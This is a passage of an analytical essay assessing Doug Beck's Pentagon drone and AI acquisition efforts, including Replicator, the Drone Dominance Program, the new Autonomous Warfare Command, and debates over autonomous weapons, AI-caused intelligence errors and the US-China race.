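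Nate Fick, a former US ambassador for cyberspace, also compares Replicator with Ukrainian output, in *U.S. Support for Ukraine Would be Cheap at Twice the Price*. (The Cipher Brief lists this essay on Beck's page, but OODA Loop names Fick as the author.)

### Did it meet the deadline?

Hicks told a conference in August 2024 that Replicator was "on track", MeriTalk reported, and Beck's deputy, Aditi Kumar, said the same in December, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Innovation Official Discusses Progress on Replicator*.

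Beck conveyed the same confidence to Congress in May 2025. He told one subcommittee that Replicator had made "enormous strides" toward fielding multiple thousands of systems by that summer. In testimony to another that month, he again mentioned multiple thousands "this summer" but also wrote that the first phase "will begin to field this summer". If fielding was only beginning that summer, the program had very little time to deliver thousands of systems by August.

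Replicator apparently delivered hundreds of drones. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025) cites several current and former officials for this, including T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase at DIU. Allen said the team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" by the time he left that summer, with "thousands more on contract" and still coming off the assembly line.

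The exact number is secret, and the public evidence for the often-repeated "only hundreds" is thin. The Congressional Research Service attributes the figure to a single former official and links to a Brookings event on Replicator. The official is probably Allen, who spoke at a Brookings event that summer and had left before the deadline. Some deliveries may have followed. But the Pentagon would have had good reason to announce that it had reached the goal, and it declined to give DefenseScoop a number.

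*Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports a more generous verdict from Allen, who thought the goal was still within reach when he left. But Replicator very likely failed at its stated aim, which was to field thousands of systems, not just sign contracts for them.

How much this counts against Beck depends on why it happened. The Washington Times spoke to a dozen people who had worked with Replicator or in related defense work, some anonymously, and they disagreed about the cause. Some blamed the ordinary acquisition process, which would support Beck's account of the Pentagon. A former official said the Trump administration had treated Replicator as a Biden-era project and "an extremely low priority". Another said the services had cut their purchases during the change of administration, so DIU had to buy drones itself to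 make up the difference. Another possible cause was California's wildfires, which had nothing to do with policy.

Other sources blamed DIU for favoring newcomers, some of whom had only prototypes and couldn't deliver quickly. This explanation is the most damaging to Beck because bringing in new companies was central to his method. An industry source added that Silicon Valley was good at marketing but that "deliverables have been lacking". Others pointed to more than 100 DIU-backed capabilities that the services were fielding. Many of these people had contracts or reputations at stake, and the Pentagon's secrecy prevents outsiders from settling the matter.

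There were also technical problems. Reuters reported that in a Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it. Crashes are normal in testing, and Beck would say it is better to have them before a war. But this one was more worrying because it happened a month before the Pentagon was supposed to have thousands of systems ready.

Replicator moved faster than many weapons programs. Within two years, the Pentagon chose systems, found the money and put thousands on contract. But some of the products already existed, including the Switchblade 600, which Ukraine had used extensively. Replicator shows that senior officials can speed up purchases by giving them personal attention. A repeatable process would have to work without that attention, and Replicator doesn't show that the Pentagon can do this.

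After he resigned, Beck told The Washington Times that DIU had been working both to deliver equipment and to help the department "build the muscle" to do it again. He welcomed Hegseth's plans to go further. The aim of helping the department repeat the process makes Replicator hard to judge, because almost any later drone purchase could count as a success for it.

### Bought, delivered and usable

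The Pentagon confirmed to The Washington Times (2025) that the whole Replicator portfolio had meanwhile moved from DIU to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within US Special Operations Command. An August 2025 memo had put the resources for Replicator's second phase, defense against small drones, into a separate task force, which announced its first purchase under that phase in January 2026.

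The Drone Dominance Program, which DIU runs, involves many more drones. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that it aims to acquire more than 200,000 small drones by 2027. At the rate Ukraine plans for 2026, it would produce that many in less than 11 days. The program invites companies to competitions called Gauntlets, where military operators fly their drones, and then orders from the best performers. The Pentagon ordered about 30,000 drones after the first Gauntlet and plans to buy about 60,000 more after the second.

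These orders give companies the demand signal Beck wanted, but deliveries have lagged. Roblin found that by late August 2026, companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered in the first round, or 60%, according to the program's public tracker. After more than five months, only three of the 11 companies had completed their orders, which were supposed to take no more than four and a half months.

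Roblin thinks the likely cause is a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts from outside China, rather than a lack of money or effort. Program officials knew about the shortage and wanted big orders to encourage new factories, which may work over several years. For now, the shortage limits what faster contracting can achieve, and it is a problem with industry rather than with the Pentagon's culture.

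A delivered drone may not be ready to fight, either. The tracker listed all the drones from three of the companies as "pending inspection", which could mean bad components or just slow paperwork. The Pentagon accepted its first batch in June 2026 and had shipped nearly 2,000 more to the services, according to *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026). Even an accepted drone needs a trained crew, a suitable warhead and a radio that works despite enemy jamming.

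The test results have improved quickly. In the first Gauntlet, 24% of the drones reached 10 kilometers. In the second, all 11 models that operators tested at long distance reached 15 kilometers. This is good evidence for Beck's belief in repeated competition, although a test range in Colorado can't reproduce everything a determined enemy would do.

Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also sent large numbers of systems to US Central Command in the Middle East that year. More than 24,000 were defenses against drones, just over 1,300 were one-way attack drones, and a little over 100 were surface or underwater vessels. Attack drones were therefore a small share of the headline total, and the figures are not evidence about forces in the Pacific.

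The US military has sent some of its attack drones into the field. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) describes the military's first squadron of one-way attack drones. Central Command announced the squadron's deployment to the Middle East in December 2025. One of its drones took off from a Navy ship, which is closer to what a war over Taiwan would require than most drone flights in Ukraine.

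### A command for autonomous warfare

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with some of the powers of a separate armed service. His reading of the war in Ukraine is close to Beck's. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes him as saying that "Ukraine's lesson is not that one type of drone wins wars". Hegseth said a system built to adapt was what counted. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command under Owen West, who is on leave as DIU's director.

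Hegseth's memo on the buying office for unmanned systems, which West also runs, says the office should produce "not a particular drone, but the ability to adapt in combat", according to Vincent (2026), in *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team*. Operators and manufacturers would work together, and units near the front would control more of the money. This plan does more to address the tension between speed and scale than Replicator's target of "multiple thousands" did.

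The Autonomous Warfare Command might also fix a weakness in how the Pentagon organized Replicator, which a Washington Times source described as "caught in between multiple departments". A single command could decide what it needs and buy it. But each service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*), and the Army has already created an autonomy command (Demarest, 2026, *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*). These service organizations could spread new methods or revive the old turf fights.

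Vincent (2026) obtained the November 30 memo containing the schedule and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Project Agincourt is to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, and the Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. Xi reportedly wanted his forces ready by 2027, and the command is due to reach its first operating capability late that year, by October 1.

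## AI risk, autonomous weapons and the idea of a race with China

Buying AI quickly carries a risk that buying cameras quickly doesn't, because a faulty AI system can mislead the people who give orders. At the 2024 Council on Foreign Relations event, a lawyer in the audience asked Beck about federal policy on military AI. Beck complained that people talk about AI as a "magic bean" that will make everything wonderful or horrible. He said it was easy to decide that AI is scary and that the government should therefore concentrate on defense and control, but he called that "a losing strategy" because "you do not win in technology by playing defense". He said the way to stay ahead of the risks was to use the technology responsibly and learn from it.

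Beck was arguing that people learn what is dangerous about AI by using it, and that in some cases the best defense against AI is more AI. Supporters of fast adoption often add that the leading country gets to influence how everyone else uses the technology. Beck didn't say this in 2024, but Beck and Plumb (2025) come close to it in *DIU and CDAO*, where they write that the United States must maintain "a robust leadership in responsible AI deployment" to protect the international order.

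### Does using AI teach its dangers?

Radha Iyengar Plumb ran the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) at the time. The best example in the article is a Navy project that used underwater drones with image-recognition software to hunt for mines. When the Navy moved the drones to a new area, the software began reporting mines that weren't there because the surroundings didn't match the data it was trained on, a problem engineers call distribution shift. Sending out a corrected version took six months, partly because people had to fly hard drives around. Commercial tools that DIU helped bring in cut that to a few days.

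The Navy discovered the fault by using the drones somewhere new, as one would expect from Beck's argument. But people can learn this way only from mistakes they can notice and survive.

A more dangerous mistake came in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN that the military had circulated a report claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, summarizes the account given by CNN's sources. An analyst asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding.

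Armed troops were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air for a US military operation when an analyst at special operations command found that the report behind it was AI-generated, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

The sources are anonymous, the Pentagon wouldn't discuss the case, and a boarding might have led only to a furious protest from Beijing. Still, the incident exposes a gap in Beck's argument. An alert analyst prevented the operation, and the military can't always count on that. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, which means the government can repeat a mistake many times before learning from it.

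### AI as a defense, and as a source of influence

Beck's second claim is most convincing where events move too fast for people. Paul Scharre, a researcher on military AI, told 80,000 Hours that swarms of drones could attack from several directions at once and react to the enemy in real time, with more coordination than humans can manage. A crew choosing targets one by one would struggle to stop such an attack. But AI that shoots down enemy drones doesn't correct errors in a military's own intelligence. A second chatbot might have either caught or repeated the mistake about the Chinese ship.

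The evidence that leadership brings influence is weaker. Beck and Plumb report that companies that followed DIU's guidelines for responsible AI also did better in their private business. If so, Pentagon standards could spread through the market. But Beck and Plumb give no figures, and DIU wrote the guidelines.

A lead is also hard to keep. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can copy the reasoning of the public commercial models that Pentagon systems are built on, without breaking into those systems. Some officials believe the United States is only about six months ahead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

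The United States and China negotiated the clearest international rule so far, which is that AI should never be allowed to decide to use nuclear weapons, as ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* recounts. American strength may have made China more willing to talk, but neither country had to win a race before they could agree.

### Did Beck change his mind?

In his November 2026 interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, Beck described the world's threats as concentric rings. The outermost ring contains "species level risks", including the management of AI and its links with cybersecurity, nuclear command and biomanufacturing. He said, "No country can deal with those challenges alone".

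That mostly fits with what he said in 2024, though it sounds like a retreat. Beck thinks humanity can manage these dangers only through a working international system, which he thinks China threatens. On this view, deterring China helps protect the means of controlling AI. On buying technology, he still urged the Pentagon, Congress and companies to grow comfortable with risk and error in his essay for Foreign Affairs (2026), translated into Russian as *Америка проигрывает гонку вооружений, но у нее еще есть шанс. Только один*.

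The newer statement changes China's role. If no country can manage AI alone, any serious arrangement has to include China, but an American buildup could make Beijing less willing to join. Beck doesn't deal with that tension when he describes the rings. Others think cooperation is possible despite the rivalry. *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026) quotes Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, saying that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking its water authorities "any more than we do".

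The rule that the two countries have agreed on also does not cover all of the nuclear risk. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI could give leaders false confidence in their information, even if a human makes the final decision. That information can come from ordinary sensors and intelligence systems with no formal connection to nuclear weapons. The report about the Chinese ship was a mistake of this kind, although no nuclear decision was at stake.

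### What responsible use requires

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. American policy doesn't ban such weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, rewritten in January 2023, requires that their design allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The directive also requires realistic testing, and some weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding.

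Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, defends this approach in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*. He says that when American leaders promise a "human in the loop", they mean that a human is always responsible for the use of force, not that someone watches each weapon until it hits. He points out that nobody supervises a bullet after a soldier fires it. He also thinks jamming makes more autonomy inevitable.

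The comparison with a bullet is weaker than it sounds, because a bullet goes roughly where the soldier aimed, while an autonomous weapon may choose its target after launch. The commander is still responsible, but may have been unable to predict that choice.

Beck and Plumb describe responsible use of AI in general as a set of habits. Companies should supply test data with their models so that the military can check after every update that the model still does what the old version did. Troops should practice with AI every day, from headquarters to the front, and record how it fails. DIU and CDAO were also setting up an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to bring the most advanced commercial models into military use, under a board that the heads of the two offices would chair. These habits are good, but those who check the technology would report to the same officials who promote it.

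DIU's best-known AI project of this period was Thunderforge, software to help commanders in the Pacific and Europe draft military plans and test them in simulations. DIU gave Scale AI a prototype contract for it in March 2025. Thunderforge isn't a weapon, and a human decides whether to adopt a plan, but staff officers who are short of time could easily come to accept whatever plan it produces.

Official policy has since put more weight on speed. In a January 2026 speech quoted by The Jerusalem Post, Hegseth announced an AI strategy meant to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". One of CNN's sources complained that there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops.

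Horowitz would accept more risk in developing cheap weapons than expensive ones, because the military will soon replace the cheap ones anyway. That makes sense for the budget but less sense for target recognition, since a cheap drone can kill the wrong people just as an expensive missile can.

### The case against autonomous weapons

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. The Navy's false alarms in mine-hunting show why prediction is hard. Software that works in one place can fail in another, and in war the enemy also tries to fool it. An error that wastes time in mine-hunting could cause an armed drone to kill civilians.

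Critics also point to a missile strike on an Iranian school in late February 2026, which killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found the central failures were a missed note from an intelligence analyst and military systems that weren't sharing information. These findings suggest a danger in using AI to choose thousands of targets when the records for checking them are no better than before, though they aren't evidence that AI misidentified the school.

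Defenders can draw the opposite lesson, because better-connected software might have alerted someone to the analyst's note. Horowitz expects algorithms to get better at recognizing when something is not a valid target. That is possible, and if testing showed it, a ban on such software would lead to more civilian deaths. But the testing would have to cover unfamiliar places and deliberate deception.

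Keeping a human in charge helps less if the human defers to the machine. Horowitz acknowledges the problem of automation bias, in which people trust an algorithm more than its performance justifies. An officer who has seen 200 correct recommendations will probably look less carefully at the next one. If it is wrong, the officer, the commander, the programmers and the official who approved the system could share responsibility, with none of them clearly to blame.

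The broadest objection is that autonomous weapons could make leaders more willing to go to war, since they would risk fewer of their own soldiers. The Nation (2026) argues that without firm limits, AI would shift emphasis from why the military chooses its targets to how quickly it can hit them, and that this could lead to "more failed wars". This objection applies even if the weapons work perfectly. It is hard to test because the same weapons might prevent a war by making an invasion look hopeless.

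Horowitz worries more about autocracies, which he thinks have stronger reasons to remove humans because they don't trust their own people. He may be right, but that wouldn't make American systems safer.

### When a supplier sets limits

Beck and Plumb ended their article by asking AI companies to contribute their technology, their thoughtfulness and their "moral compass". About a year later, the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over ethical limits on the military's use of its model, Claude. Anthropic refused to remove guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Desmarais (2026) in *AI on the battlefield*. The Pentagon cancelled the contract and turned to OpenAI. In August 2026 a judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for "arrogance", the Associated Press reported in Fortune.

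This is a drawback of relying on commercial technology that Beck's argument doesn't account for. A company that sells only weapons will rarely object to their use, but one with many civilian customers can object because it doesn't depend on the Pentagon's business. The Pentagon did find another supplier, though, which supports Beck's preference for competition. The open software interfaces that he and Plumb call for would also make it easier to switch.

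The punishment may do more lasting damage than the refusal. Beck spent years trying to convince technology companies that the Pentagon could be a good customer, and some will now wonder what happens if they disagree with it. A company's terms are a poor substitute for law, since a new contract or chief executive can change them. But when official guidance is thin, they may be one of the few outside checks on military AI.

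### When faster fielding makes both sides less safe

Discussions of Beck's work use the language of a race. The United States Studies Centre advertises its interview with him, *AI, hypersonics and the future of defence innovation with Doug Beck*, as a discussion of how the United States is using technology to "get ahead of or even catch up to China". Whether a race makes either side safer depends on what the two countries are building and how well it works.

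Suppose two countries can either test their military AI carefully or rush it into service. Each wants to avoid wars it didn't choose. The chance that the other side attacks in a given year is 2% if they are evenly matched, 5% if the other side is ahead and 0.5% if it is behind. Carefully tested software has a 0.1% chance each year of starting a war by mistake. For rushed software the chance is 1%, and either country's software can cause the war. The numbers are invented, but they show how the trap works. For one of the countries, the yearly risks are roughly these:

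| | Attack by the other side | War through software error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test carefully | 2% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Only this country rushes | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Only the other country rushes | 5% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Both rush | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Each country is safer if it rushes, whatever the other does, so restraint by one side alone is a bad answer. But when both rush, each faces a 4% risk instead of the 2.2% it would face if both held back. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety lead its rival to respond, and both can end up less safe. The third row is the outcome Ruzic fears when warning of "shrinking windows of superiority" if adversaries adapt faster.

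Now suppose the new systems mainly help defenders, so that once both countries have them the chance of an attack falls from 2% to 0.5%. With careful testing, the total risk is 0.7%, and both countries are safer. If both rush, the total is 2.5%, slightly higher than before they had the systems, because the risk from careless testing outweighs the benefit of deterrence.

Anti-ship drones based on Taiwan are close to purely defensive, because they could sink an invasion fleet but pose little threat to Chinese cities. Long-range drones that could destroy missiles on the Chinese mainland are more dangerous in a crisis, because both sides might see an advantage in striking first. The distinction isn't always clear, since China claims Taiwan as its own territory and objects to American arms there. Still, it matters more than the total number of drones, and Beck doesn't make it in his general call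 for speed and scale.

Reliability also matters for deterrence. Horowitz warns against deploying systems that seem good for deterrence but that the military would not really trust in a war. If Chinese intelligence learned of their faults, it might not trust them either.

### One race or two?

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, argues in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that people confuse two races. One is the competition with China for economic and military supremacy. The other is the race to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He describes this second race as humanity against its own creations. He wants the United States to "dominate the first without triggering disaster in the second".

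Beall's program for the military race sounds like a more extreme version of Beck's. Beall wants the Pentagon to be twice as lethal at half the cost and to do in days what once took months. But he says the race to superintelligence "cannot be won with China—only survived", and he wants a treaty with China because nobody yet knows how to steer such systems reliably.

His distinction helps with a major argument of 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower AI development, and that some officials answered, "What about China?" That reply mixes up the two races. "You don't need ChatGPT to launch precision weapons", Horowitz says, and most of the drones the United States could buy for Taiwan don't need the most powerful models. The United States could agree with China to slow those models and still buy the drones.

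The separation is less clear for intelligence and planning tools, which use the same models that civilian companies are racing to improve. The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell was meant to bring such models into the military. A treaty limiting these models would also restrict some of what Beck wants to buy.

Horowitz, Plumb and Lauren Kahn question the idea that the AI race has a single finish line. Horowitz calls the competition "a marathon rather than a sprint". He and Plumb argue in Foreign Affairs that the best models won't help the United States if its military and intelligence agencies are slow to adopt them. In another Foreign Affairs article, Horowitz and Kahn doubt that one breakthrough will settle the competition for good. They expect companies to keep overtaking one another, so a country that falls behind can catch up.

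He compares AI with the railroad, rifle and telegraph. The Prussians invented none of these but used all three to defeat France in 1870. The comparison supports Beck's emphasis on adoption, but it weakens the case for skipping tests to save a few months. Horowitz and Plumb aren't neutral. Plumb ran the Pentagon's AI office, and Horowitz worked at the Pentagon when several offices launched Replicator, a program he wanted to have ten times the money. Their view could also be wrong if AI begins to improve itself, a possibility Beall raises, because a small lead might then grow quickly instead of disappearing.

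### Is the threat inflated?

Other critics question whether China is as far ahead, or as threatening, as talk of a race suggests. In Foreign Affairs' *Who Will Win The Next War?* (2026), Scharre writes about how new technologies threaten America's military advantage, while Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once led US forces in the Pacific, calls panic over China's military edge "misguided".

Ben Freeman, who co-wrote *The Trillion Dollar War Machine*, argues in Fair Observer's *Is America Building a $1.5 Trillion War Machine to Fight China?* that the military-industrial complex needs a lasting enemy to justify its size, and that Washington exaggerates the danger from China. He doesn't mention Beck. About 54% of the Pentagon's budget goes to contractors, which spend money on lobbying, campaign donations and jobs for former officials. Freeman notes that the US military budget is already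 about three times China's.

That comparison overstates the American advantage around Taiwan. Wages and production costs are lower in China, and the United States spreads its forces across the world while China can concentrate its forces near its own coast. Freeman's account of the contractors' incentives is more persuasive, and it applies to new defense companies as well as old ones.

Freeman partly agrees with Beck about what to buy. He accepts that competition with China in AI, robotics and drones is real, and he criticizes spending on older weapons at the expense of newer technology. He objects mainly to the size of the total budget. A $1.5 trillion annual budget could add nearly $6 trillion to the national debt over a decade, and he sees the money benefiting "all defense contractors", old and new. Little of this criticism applies to Beck's drones if the Pentagon buys them in place of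 older weapons, but all of it applies if the Pentagon buys them in addition to everything else.
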